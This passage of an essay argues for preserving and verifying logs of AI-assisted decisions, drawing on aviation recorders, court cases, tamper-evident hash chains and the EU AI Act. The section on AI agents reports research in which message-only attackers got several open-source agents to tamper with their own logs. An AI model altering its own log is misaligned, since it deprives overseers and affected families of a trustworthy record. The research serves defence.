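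The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes the case that prompted a change. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over aircraft waiting there before climbing away. Nobody was hurt. By the time Air Canada's managers learned how serious the event was, the recorder had erased its recording of the approach. The NTSB still found several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the two pilots made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at.

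In October 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders for new aircraft and listed 14 events since 2003 in which investigators had lost audio. By January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more. That month a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely 14 minutes after declaring an emergency, but nobody pulled the circuit breaker in time to stop the recorder, which recorded over the audio of the emergency.

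*Some of Our CVR Data Are Missing* (Cookson, 2025) covers 92 accidents and incidents on passenger flights between 2014 and 2024 for which investigators had no usable cockpit audio. Some had more than one cause.

| Why the audio was missing | Events |
|---|---|
| The flight went on for longer than the recorder could store | 12 |
| Nobody switched the recorder off promptly after landing | 30 |
| Investigators learned of the event late | 20 |
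| Other reasons, such as a recorder lost at sea | 7 |
| Unknown | 27 |

Several of these recordings were lost even though someone had tried to save them. After a near collision over Germany, a captain wanted to preserve the audio, but the airline's technical division overruled him. In New Zealand, a crew had pulled the circuit breakers, but maintenance staff pushed them back in and restored power to the recorder.

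A longer loop helps most on long flights. Cookson judges that 25 hours would have been enough in all 12 of those cases if someone had then switched the recorder off promptly. A longer loop helps less when people are slow to recognise what has happened. The Air Canada aircraft made eight more flights, totalling 41 hours, before the airline secured its data, so even a 25-hour recorder would have overwritten the San Francisco approach that prompted the recommendation.

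### The 25-hour rule and the pilots' objections

The FAA's final rule took effect on 2 February 2026. Congress had already set some of the dates in a May 2024 law, which also required operators to refit existing airliners. The FAA left refitting out of its own rule, partly because of the cost. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an August 2026 notice, confirms that Congress's refitting requirement binds operators without any further rule.

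| Aircraft that need a 25-hour recorder | Date |
|---|---|
| New aircraft flown by airlines, and new airliner types with 30 or more seats | Built from 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with at most 29 seats | Built from 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft below 27,000 kg | Built from 2 February 2029 |
| Existing aircraft flown by airlines, and existing airliner types with 30 or more seats | Refitted by 16 May 2030 |

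(The two middle rows cover only aircraft that already had to carry a voice recorder.)

On a new aircraft, the longer recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than the two-hour model. Refitting an existing aircraft costs more because the operator has to buy a new unit. The FAA estimated that new units for the 23,273 existing aircraft with recorders would cost $25,000 each, or about $582 million in total. Building in enough memory from the start is much cheaper, and the same is surely true of a hospital's software.

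Thirty-seven commenters on the proposal, including several pilots' unions, raised privacy concerns. Some feared leaks. Others thought crews would censor themselves if an employer might later misread their conversation, and that this could cause accidents. Many expected punishment or lawsuits, and a few pointed out that 25 hours of audio would include earlier flights unrelated to the event.

The FAA replied that its regulations forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, and that nobody had ever reported it for misusing one. It judged that the benefit to investigations outweighed the risk to privacy. But it said that it has no power over a recording once it has returned the recorder to the owner, and that pilots should raise their concerns with the airlines. This is a weak answer for a pilot whose main worry is the airline. A doctor would have the same worry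 about a log held by her own hospital.

### The bargain in Annex 13

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. Desjardin (2020), in *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*, sets out the main ones. An investigation's only objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion "blame or liability". Investigators must be independent of the regulator and anyone else who could interfere, and must work separately from any court case.

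Pilots accept being recorded in the cockpit in return for a promise that investigators won't pass the recordings on for other purposes. The promise also covers transcripts of the recordings, statements that investigators take from witnesses, and private medical information. Under an exception known as the balancing test, a designated authority, often a court, can allow another use if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones.

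Choi and Truxal (2024), in *Accessibility of investigation records from the aircraft accident at Bijlmermeer*, break the test into ten steps. One is to ask whether releasing the record would serve the purpose of the request. Another is, where possible, to refer the requester to whoever holds the original document. The authority should also write down its reasons, so that later decisions are consistent.

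Countries vary in how well they keep the promise. According to Desjardin's figures from October 2020, worldwide implementation was 49 per cent for laws that protect cockpit recordings from release and 42 per cent for arrangements that let investigators and courts cooperate while keeping their inquiries separate.

IFALPA's *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, asks ICAO to extend protection to cockpit recordings made on any device, including a mobile phone. This may be reasonable for cockpits, but the same definition in a hospital would cover a recording that a daughter made on her own phone while doctors explained why they wanted to stop her mother's ventilator. It is hard to see why the hospital should have a say in how she uses it.

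### Does disclosure make people say less?

The pilots' central argument is that people speak less freely if their words may end up in court. Kenneth Quinn, then general counsel of the Flight Safety Foundation, made this argument in 2012. He was mostly concerned with airlines' confidential reporting programmes, in which staff admit mistakes that nobody else noticed. If courts could demand those reports, he argued, staff would stop writing them, and airlines would have to go back to learning from crashes. He also had reason to worry about cockpit audio, because someone had leaked the last cockpit recording from a 2008 Spanair crash and it had ended up on the internet.

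Courts have not always accepted the argument for protecting accident investigation records. In 2012, a Greek court convicted airline staff over a crash that killed 120 people, using the investigators' draft and final reports as evidence. In a case about an Air France crash, a Canadian judge found no evidence that releasing cockpit audio would make pilots talk less. But an English court quashed the notices and fines that a Norfolk coroner had issued to the chief air accident investigator, according to a list of decisions kept by ICAO.

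The fullest discussion is in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022). In March 2015, Air Canada flight 624 hit the ground while trying to land in a snowstorm at Halifax. Everyone survived, but 25 people went to hospital. Passengers sued the airline, its pilots, Airbus and others for negligence, and Airbus asked for the cockpit recording to help defend itself. Canada's Transportation Safety Board had the only copy and refused to release it. The airline and pilots also objected to its release.

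The pilots were alive and had given evidence, but they couldn't remember a good deal. Airbus charted the gaps. For example, the pilots didn't recall whether they had received weather updates, or whether they had discussed using another runway or flying elsewhere as visibility fell. The judge listened to the recording in private and decided that nothing else could fill the important gaps. The Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold his order to release the recording.

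The majority treated the recording as specially protected evidence, because Canadian law presumes that cockpit audio is confidential. The party that wants it must show that it is relevant, that it has real weight as evidence and that no other source is adequate. The judge then weighs this against the pilots' privacy and the effect on safety. The judge can remove irrelevant conversation, limit who hears the rest and order its destruction after the case. Nobody may use the recording to discipline the pilots. The two dissenting judges agreed with most of this test but thought that the first judge had applied it wrongly, partly because he had wanted a "complete understanding" of what the crew knew, which would justify releasing almost any recording.

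The safety board had also warned that pilots might erase recordings if courts released them too often. The majority rejected this argument outright, reasoning that people should not be granted secrecy just because they would otherwise break the law. The majority took more seriously the concern that pilots would censor themselves, but said that courts should not exaggerate it.

This seems right, although the evidence is thin on both sides. A judge who finds no proof that pilots talk less has not shown that they talk as much as before, and what people decide not to say is difficult to measure. The small study by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that keeping an AI result on file can affect radiologists' decisions a little. The fear is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the effect is large enough to justify denying a court the only evidence of how someone died.

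### From aircraft to robots and cars

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot had caused an accident. In 2022 they and two colleagues published, for discussion, a first draft of an open standard for social robots, such as those that keep older people company. The draft covers sensor readings, movements and control decisions. Winfield also helped to write the engineering body IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which includes what accident investigators should be able to obtain.

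These proposals copy the flight recorder more closely than they copy the terms on which its recordings are used. Winfield and Jirotka wanted the black box to help establish accountability and responsibility, whereas investigators under Annex 13 do not assign blame. For a family, Winfield and Jirotka's aim is an improvement. But a designer can't supply an independent investigator along with the box, and without one it is unclear who would examine its records.

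Cars have had a simpler version for years, the event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar measurements around a crash. The European Union has required one in every new car since July 2024. The United States doesn't require them but sets standards for those that manufacturers fit, and in December 2024 its road safety regulator decided to lengthen the period recorded before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds. Such data can help settle disputes like the one over Autopilot in Katy, Texas.

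EU and US law differ on who may use the data. EU law requires the data to be anonymous and lets national authorities have it only for accident research and analysis, which is close to Annex 13. US federal law treats the data as the property of the car's owner or lessee, and a court can order its release. A bereaved family would usually be better off under the US rule.

Car recorders also show how automatic triggers can miss serious events. A typical trigger is a change in speed of 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds. Hitting a wall easily sets this off, but hitting a pedestrian may slow a heavy car too little to do so. Unless the recorder has another trigger, it may save nothing about a collision that killed a pedestrian.

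### How treatment decisions differ from crashes

An airliner crash is obvious, but when a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, the death is expected and looks the same whether the decision was right or rested on a wrong entry in the scoring tool. The approach to San Francisco is a closer parallel, because the people who could have saved the recording did not yet know they needed it.

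A loop is therefore the wrong design for a hospital. Beth's son might not speak to a lawyer until a year after her death. If her insurer kept only its most recent records, it would have overwritten hers long before he asked. The law may set how long a log must be kept, but no hospital or insurer should delete records just because the log is full. Early flight recorders used loops because they could hold very little, but the Amsterdam tool's inputs take up almost no space.

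The second difference is who investigates. After a serious accident, an official body with no stake in the airline collects the recorders, extracts the data and publishes a report. A hospital usually holds its own log and carries out its own first review, and even the best log is of limited use if the people under suspicion decide whether anyone examines it. England gave its health service a national safety investigator in 2023, with power to keep much of what it gathers confidential, but the investigator was set up to study problems across the system, not to examine each disputed death. Insurers and armies are even less likely to face an outside investigator who can take their records without being invited.

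Doctors can explain their decisions afterwards, whereas pilots may die in a crash and leave the recording as the only account of what happened in the cockpit. This weakens the comparison only partly, because surviving witnesses can forget or disagree. The pilots of flight 624 survived but couldn't remember important parts of the descent. After an emergency evacuation of a Qantas aircraft in Sydney in 2019, the captain and the customer service manager gave conflicting accounts, and Cookson notes that the missing audio could have settled the matter. If investigators need recordings even when they have several honest witnesses, a coroner needs them at least as much when the only witnesses are the doctors who made the decision.

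A pilot usually shares the fate of her passengers, which gives her a strong reason to want every danger understood. Dr A doesn't risk her life when she orders withdrawal, and the analyst in the Airwars story is nowhere near the strike. They may want to prevent mistakes just as sincerely, but because they survive, they can also influence what happens to the record. Canada's safety board told the court that it had seen cases in which pilots might have erased cockpit audio, though it couldn't tell whether they had meant to.

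Finally, a cockpit recorder captures professionals who knew about the microphone when they took the job. A recording of a family meeting also captures a daughter on one of the worst days of her life, talking about her mother's illness, money and faith. Her privacy deserves more protection than a pilot's. That protection should keep strangers from hearing the recording, but the hospital shouldn't be able to cite her privacy as a reason to withhold it from her.

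### May a hospital keep the record from a court?

Secrecy is easier to defend in aviation because a family has other sources. The investigators publish a report, and the NTSB releases a transcript of the relevant conversation even though US law forbids it to release the audio. If a hospital adopted the same secrecy without an independent investigator or a public report, only the hospital would know what was in the record, and the family would have no other source to check its account against.

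The Supreme Court of Canada quoted an earlier inquiry's warning that absolute secrecy could leave an injured or dead passenger "deprived of the only evidence available" about the cause of the accident. A patient who can't testify, and whose relatives were not in the room when a doctor filled in the scoring tool, is normally in that position.

Statements that staff give to a safety investigator after a death deserve strong protection, because many people would say little without it, and a court can still question the same people itself. The AI system's log doesn't deserve this secrecy, because it comes from the patient's care rather than a safety inquiry, and the software writes it whether or not anyone is willing to be candid. Quinn himself accepted that disclosing compulsory reports has no real chilling effect, because people have to file them anyway. Similarly, Annex 13's list of protected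 records includes cockpit voice recordings and investigators' analysis of the flight data, but not the raw data.

Another reason not to protect the log is that protection would let a hospital make part of a decision secret simply by using AI for it. Courts can already obtain a patient's chart, so they could read Dr A's note but not the record of what the tool displayed.

Recordings of doctors talking among themselves are a harder case. The Canadian procedure is a good model here. A judge listens first, removes what is irrelevant and restricts who hears the rest. But the procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the recording, and a bereaved family often couldn't meet it. Airbus could show that it needed the cockpit audio by comparing the pilots' answers with the safety board's published report, which drew on that audio. Beth's son has no such report. When a decision can't be undone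 and the person it was about can't testify, the hospital or insurer should have to explain why the court doesn't need the recording.

Doctors might respond by avoiding the tool, or by consulting a chatbot on their own phones, where the hospital logs nothing. That would be a real loss, but Canada's ban on using cockpit recordings to discipline pilots suggests a way to reduce it. A hospital could promise not to punish staff on the basis of the log alone, except for deliberate falsification, and still give the log to the family's lawyer. The promise would address what many staff fear most, and the family would lose nothing. Disclosure may even help the staff. In the flight 624 case, a defendant wanted the recording, and a log could similarly help a doctor who had good reasons to disagree with the tool.

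Military records are the most difficult. The file on a strike may expose informants or surveillance methods, so an army can't simply give it to the family of a man it killed. But it could let a judge with security clearance read the file in private, as the Canadian judge listened to the cockpit recording, and decide what the family can safely be told. If the army instead kept the file to itself and learned from it, it might well become more careful, but nobody outside would learn whether the man was a fighter, or whether an analyst had read the evidence that he wasn't.

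## Showing that a record has not been altered

A judge who reads a strike file in private, or a lawyer who obtains a hospital's log, still has to decide whether to believe it. The army or hospital may have held the record for years before anyone asked for it, and could have changed it in that time.

People who call a record "reliable" may mean any of four things. In the ventilator example, the log records that user 318 changed "patient values" from 0 to 1 at 14:03:05.

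| Property | How the entry could lack it | What helps to show it |
|---|---|---|
| It was true when made | The patient never said that disability would be unacceptable | Other evidence, such as the transcript of the family meeting |
| Someone made it at the stated time | A doctor typed it at 20:10, after the death, and dated it 14:03 | A time from a source outside the hospital |
| Nobody has changed it since | The original entry named a different user | A hash chain with an outside anchor |
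| Nothing is missing around it | The tool had shown another result at 14:02, which nobody kept | Comparison with records from other systems |

Most technology for protecting logs deals with later changes and, to some extent, with timing, but it can't make a false entry true. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the false shortfalls that the Post Office's Horizon accounting system recorded. English courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters partly on Horizon's figures.

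### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain gives each entry a code that depends on the entry itself and on the code before it. Real codes need a computer, but a toy version is easy to check by hand. Multiply the previous code by 7, add the time as a four-digit number, and keep the last three digits. Three events from the ventilator example then give these codes:

| Event | Calculation | Code |
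|---|---|---|
| 14:00, file summary appears | 0 × 7 + 1400 = 1400 | 400 |
| 14:03, doctor enters the patient's values | 400 × 7 + 1403 = 4203 | 203 |
| 16:45, doctor orders withdrawal | 203 × 7 + 1645 = 3066 | 066 |

Suppose that after a complaint someone changes 14:03 to 15:50, so that the doctor seems to have waited for the family meeting. Anyone who repeats the calculation for that entry now gets 350, which doesn't match the stored 203. The editor can replace 203 with 350, but then the order to withdraw should have the code 095 (from 350 × 7 + 1645 = 4095), and the log still has 066. To hide the change, the editor has to recalculate every later code as well.

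With the toy method, someone can easily alter a record without changing its code. Changing 14:03 to 04:03, for example, leaves the code at 203. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 code.

Even with SHA-256, a custodian who controls the whole log can recalculate all the codes. The hospital could change the time, store 350 and 095, and give the family's lawyer a chain in which every calculation is correct. A computer could do this for a million entries in about a minute. A chain on its own can therefore reveal changes made by a careless editor, or by one who can reach only part of the log, but not changes made by the hospital.

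### Anchoring the chain outside

The hospital can remedy this by sending the latest code to someone it doesn't control, which engineers call anchoring. If the hospital had sent 066 at 17:00, an altered chain ending in 095 would not match it. The recipient gets only a code, so they learn almost nothing about the patient.

Anchoring also exposes backdating. Suppose the hospital sends out a code every hour, and at 20:10 a doctor adds an entry dated 14:30. If she puts it at the end of the log, the 21:00 code is the first to cover it. If she inserts it among the afternoon's entries, the codes from 15:00 onwards no longer match.

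Cryptographers first worked on a different threat, an intruder who breaks into a computer and edits its log to hide the break-in. *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, 1997) proposed sealing each stretch of the log with a secret key. The computer derives the next key from the old one by a calculation that nobody can reverse, then erases the old one. An intruder who arrives at 17:00 finds the current key but can't work back to the 14:03 key, so he can't forge the seal made with it. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, 1998) combined changing keys with a hash chain. A separate trusted machine kept the starting key and could use it to check the whole log.

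These designs suit a hospital that is worried about hackers. But a hospital that held the starting key could forge any seal, which is a problem when a family distrusts the hospital after a disputed death. And no design can be used to verify what an intruder, or a dishonest hospital, writes after taking control of the machine.

*Agent Flight Recorder*, the 2026 design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, assumes that the operator itself may want to alter the record. It chains the events and groups them into batches of, say, 100. It then calculates one code for each batch and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single owner can rewrite it.

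The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A plain log revealed none of the changes. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions, missing only the last entry because no later code depended on it. Adding batch codes exposed changes there too. Only anchoring exposed a "fork", in which the operator keeps two versions of the log, each consistent in itself, and shows them to different people. A hospital with something to hide would probably try a fork, since it would want to hand over a complete and tidy file.

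The protection adds little time or storage, and it can be inexpensive. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch, but that delay is too short for a doctor to notice. At the prices the researchers assumed, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. On the cheaper network, a hospital could anchor its log every hour for a year for about $20.

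Batch size matters more for a hospital than for the researchers, who assume one event per second, which fills a batch of 100 in under two minutes. A log of decisions about life support might gain three entries in an afternoon, so a batch of 100 could stay open for weeks. Until it closed, the hospital could rewrite it without contradicting any published code. The hospital should instead anchor at fixed intervals, and also immediately after any order to withdraw treatment.

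Showing that a record has not been altered probably doesn't require a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one for organisations that haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust, but accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for those that have. A hospital can choose such a service years before any particular patient dies. The patient's family then has to trust that the service didn't conspire with the hospital, which seems reasonable to ask.

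An outsider also has to notice when the codes stop arriving, because an operator can delay anchoring while it decides what the log should contain. Anchoring can't reveal events that were never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that special hardware could one day make the recorder harder to bypass, by proving to outsiders that its software was running unmodified.

### How AI agents store their logs

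Many AI agents have none of this protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines open-source agents that people run on their own computers and connect to their files, email and messaging accounts. Most of these agents write their logs to a plain text file, which a malicious add-on can overwrite.

The researchers attacked four popular agents, using the recommended default settings wherever possible. An attacker who could only send messages to the agent tampered with the log on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and IronClaw, which its developers had designed with security as a priority. The attack failed on Nanobot. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, so the results show that the attack can work but not how often it would.

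These are general-purpose assistants, and a hospital's software may well be better protected. But any agent that has permission to change files can change its own log if the log is one of them. Pirch and colleagues recommend letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using append-only or tamper-evident storage. Append-only means that programs can add entries but not alter old ones, and Linux has long offered it as a setting for individual files. This protects the log from the agent, but the hospital could still alter it because an administrator can switch the setting off.

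### Late edits to medical charts

Electronic health record systems have for years kept audit logs that list who opened or changed each part of a chart, and when. The system writes these logs in the background, so someone who falsifies a note may not think of them.

The best-known example is the murder trial of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor. In May 1998 he killed a patient, Winifred Mellor, and then added entries to her computer record, backdated by months, that gave her a history of angina. The software also stored the real time of each entry, which showed that he had typed them on the afternoon she died. This evidence helped to convict him in 2000. Mellor could no longer say that she had never complained of angina, and the same entries in a paper chart might have gone unquestioned.

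Lawyers in American malpractice cases look for the same mismatch between the time a note gives and the time someone typed it. If a nurse's note describes a normal check at 02:00 and the audit log shows that she wrote it at 09:30, after the patient had collapsed, the lawyer can ask why. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to hand over the audit log for the period after an operation. These logs can also show whether a doctor who claims to have reviewed a test result ever opened it.

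There is often an innocent reason for a late entry, since a nurse who is trying to restart someone's heart can't type at the same time. Most hospitals allow late entries if staff label them as late. Reviewers can use the log to tell a labelled late entry from one that someone has passed off as written at the time. The log may not show what a note said before it was changed, though, because some systems log that a user edited a note without logging the earlier wording. For decisions about life support, a hospital should keep every version.

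The audit log needs protection too. If the hospital's own administrators can edit it, a recorded time that incriminates the hospital is still strong evidence, but one that clears it is much weaker. An honest hospital therefore gains from anchoring its logs, because it can later show that it didn't alter them.

### Getting a machine record into court

In US federal courts, anyone who offers a record must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. This is a low standard. The hospital's records manager can testify about how the system makes its log, or sign a certificate instead. For a copy of electronic data, the certificate can rely on hashes, since a copy with the same hash as the original is almost certainly identical to it.

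A party can also use Rule 901(b)(9) by showing that the process behind the record "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* found only 19 federal opinions that discussed this method between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had used it in only two of them, while 13 mentioned the testimony of a witness with knowledge. The essay criticises the rule for confusing whether a record is genuine with whether it is accurate. In one case, a Mississippi court refused to admit data on a UPS truck's movements on certificates alone, because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy.

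Whether a log shows what an AI displayed is easy to separate from whether the AI's output was accurate. The family's lawyer can offer the log to prove that Dr A saw "withdraw 64%" on her screen, even if 64 per cent was a poor estimate. But the estimate's accuracy matters a great deal if the hospital offers it to prove that withdrawing treatment was right.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 deals with the second use. An expert witness who relies on an AI system already has to show that it is reliable, but the rules are less clear about a witness who only ran the system. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

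The judiciary's evidence committee published a first version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the committee's chair, describes a revised version under which a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, and would have to notify the other side in advance. Under a draft note, judges would be expected to consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A hospital with poor logs might therefore be unable to use an AI tool's output in its own defence.

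The rule is not in force and may never be. The evidence committee did not recommend it for adoption in May 2026, and according to Proskauer, the committee above it sent the draft back for further study in June. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the evidence committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if officials revive it, the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

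The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. It would require a party who claims that AI fabricated a recording to produce some evidence of it. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher bar than usual. Suppose a daughter recorded the doctors on her phone, and the hospital gave a court some evidence that she had faked the audio. If she had sent a hash of the file to a timestamping service on the evening of the recording, she could prove that the file existed before any lawsuit. This wouldn't prove that the recording was genuine, but it would show that she had very little time to fake it.

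### The missing data in the Benavides case

A record can be intact but inaccessible. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had looked away to pick up his phone. Like other pedestrian deaths, hers did not involve a decision about an identified person, but the lawsuit over the crash shows what can happen when a provider holds the main copy of the record.

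*Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by the Washington Post reporters Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car's computer compiled a "snapshot" of what its systems detected before the crash. The car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla almost at once, Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computer units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him some data on a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted.

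The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed. The plaintiffs asked for the crash data from May 2023. Tesla handed over camera footage and some logs, but said that it couldn't find the snapshot and had concluded that the car never sent it. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two units from the Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so Tesla had had it "all along".

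One of those experts was a hacker known online as greentheonly. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla had proposed switching on the unit to see what it contained, but he objected because that could start updates that might overwrite the data. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the key data within minutes.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence. Testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team suggested that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found Tesla negligent but did not find that it had withheld the data on purpose, and she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' search costs. Tesla's lawyer admitted the company had been "clumsy".

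Both sides then used the data at trial. A video made from it showed the car detecting a pedestrian about 116 feet away, a distance a car covers in roughly 1.3 seconds at 62 miles an hour. The plaintiffs argued that the system should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports an award against the company of $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The case was still pending there in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026)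 filed a brief supporting the company.

A hash chain on Tesla's servers might have shown whether someone had deleted an entry, but it wouldn't have helped anyone find the snapshot. The plaintiffs got it because the police still had a second copy. That copy was useless for five years because the Highway Patrol had relied on Tesla to read it. Fortune (2018) reported an earlier case, a fatal crash in California whose data was in a proprietary format that only Tesla could read. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he couldn't extract the data if the same crash happened today.

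### Choosing a custodian

Four kinds of custodian could hold the record of an AI-assisted decision. One is an escrow agent, an independent company that stores something and releases it on conditions agreed in advance.

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, such as the hospital | Already has the chart, the log and the duty of confidentiality | Its own decision is in question |
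| Provider of the AI system | Understands the data and can rerun the model | May be sued too, and may close or change its format |
| Regulator | Usually has no stake in one patient's case | May lack the staff and software to read the data, and a central store would attract hackers |
| Escrow agent | Has no part in the decision | Depends on the deployer for its fees, and can store only what it receives |

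The hospital has to keep the full record because its staff need it for other patients and for their own reviews. But it shouldn't hold the only copy. Keeping a copy with the provider helps when the two have opposing interests, as they might if each blamed the other for a death. It helps much less when an insurer and the company that makes its prediction program belong to the same corporate group.

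For most hospitals and insurers, an escrow agent seems the best choice for the second copy. On the day of the decision, the hospital's software would send an encrypted copy to the agent and the matching code to a timestamping service. The contract should require the agent to release the copy when a court or coroner orders it, whether or not the hospital agrees, and to report any day when nothing arrives. The agent should also open a few test files every year with software that doesn't depend on the provider. Such a test in 2019 could have shown the Highway Patrol that it couldn't read the box it was storing.

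If only the hospital has the encryption key to the second copy, it can make the copy unreadable by losing the key. If the agent has the key, its employees can read what a daughter said about her mother's last wishes. The key could instead be split into three parts, any two of which open the file, with the hospital, the agent and the regulator each holding one. The hospital then couldn't block access, and the agent couldn't read anything alone. Each patient's file should have its own key, because in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, a court that obtained the key to a whole batch could read every event in it, including those about other patients.

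An army can't send its strike files to a commercial escrow company, but it could deposit a copy with an inspector general or a security-cleared court outside the chain of command, and publish the codes, which reveal nothing about informants or surveillance. Publishing one code every hour, whether or not there had been a strike, would also hide when its analysts were busy. A judge who opened the file ten years later could then check that the analyst's three minutes were still recorded as the system had logged them.

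## Laws that require AI logs and how long they must be kept

A judge can check a strike file after ten years only if the army still has it, and few laws require anyone to keep AI logs that long. The EU's AI Act, which has the most detailed logging rules, requires logs to be kept for at least six months. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover the strike in the Airwars story.

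### What an EU log must contain

The logging duty applies to "high-risk" systems. Some are listed in Annex III, such as systems for emergency triage. Others belong to products that EU safety law already regulates and that an outside body must assess before sale.

The rule itself, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires such a system to be able to record events automatically for as long as it exists. The log must cover events relevant to

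- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on sale;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

All of this concerns how well the system works, not what happened to a particular person. The Act doesn't specify what data to record, according to aai-institute's guide to record-keeping. Providers have to work that out from a risk assessment and the system's purpose. The maker of a scoring tool for ventilated patients might therefore log that the tool ran at 14:03:06 with weights file 2 and returned no error. Engineers could use that log to trace faults, but it would omit the patient's twelve codes and the 64 per cent that Dr A saw. A regulator might well reject such a log for a tool that doctors use in decisions about life support, but Article 12 doesn't expressly rule it out.

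The Act lists specific items to log for only one use, remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. These systems must log at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A record of who verified the result would be valuable in any decision about someone who can't testify. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, presents these items as the minimum for all high-risk systems. The Act doesn't require them for other high-risk systems, but a hospital could ask for them when it buys a tool.

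Even read broadly, Article 12 covers only what the system records automatically. It doesn't require anyone to keep Dr A's first view, the scribe's draft of her note or a recording of the family meeting.

### The six-month minimum

Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The six months presumably start when the system writes each entry. Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after it goes on the market. Nine years after a system's release, a lawyer could therefore still find out how its designers meant it to work, but might not be able to find out what it had displayed about a patient.

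The word "appropriate" could support a period longer than six months. If doctors use a tool to help decide whether to withdraw life support, and families have years to sue, six months looks too short. But a hospital could answer that the tool's purpose is to inform doctors, not to supply evidence to courts. Until a court or regulator settles the question, only cautious hospitals will keep their logs for longer than six months.

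Articles 19 and 26(6) mention data protection law in particular as a possible reason for a different period. Under the GDPR, organisations may not keep personal data for longer than they need it. But the GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data, so once the patient has died, her own data gives the hospital no GDPR reason to delete the log. The log also contains data about living people, such as user 318, and doctors' duty of confidentiality generally continues after a death. Even so, an organisation may refuse under the GDPR to erase data it needs for legal claims. A hospital that deleted such a log after six months would struggle to show that privacy law required the deletion.

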